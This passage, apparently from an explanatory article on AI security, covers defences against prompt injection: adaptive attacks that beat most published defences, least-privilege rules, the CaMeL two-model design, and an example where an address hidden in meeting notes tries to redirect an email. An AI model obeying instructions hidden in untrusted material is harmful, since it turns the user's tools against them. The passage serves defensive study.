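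The tests with human attackers are the most informative, because fixed sets of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of those defences.

### Limiting what a hijacked system can do

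Because a model may fail to recognise an attack, David C recommends ordinary software safeguards that restrict what the system can do. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that others can trick into using its special privileges on their behalf. A developer should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

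One simple rule is that a model processing material from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the user's files, because the stranger can't. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a similar principle for agents, which are models that act through tools. Once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

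CaMeL, a system described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), applies this idea by dividing the work between two language models. One model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan. The other reads untrusted material but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

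Suppose a user asks the system to send some meeting notes to Bob, and an attacker has hidden a different address in the notes. The plan is to look up Bob's address in the contacts. If the false address reaches the sending step anyway, the program can trace it to the notes and block the message without having to recognise the hidden text as an attack.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and completes a comparable share of tasks, but Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as noticeable. A system that fixes its plan in advance will have particular trouble with requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan depends on untrusted text.

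David C also advises operators to log what their models read and do. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds. But limiting a model's tools doesn't prevent an altered share-price chart from slanting its advice, because the model needs no tool to give advice.
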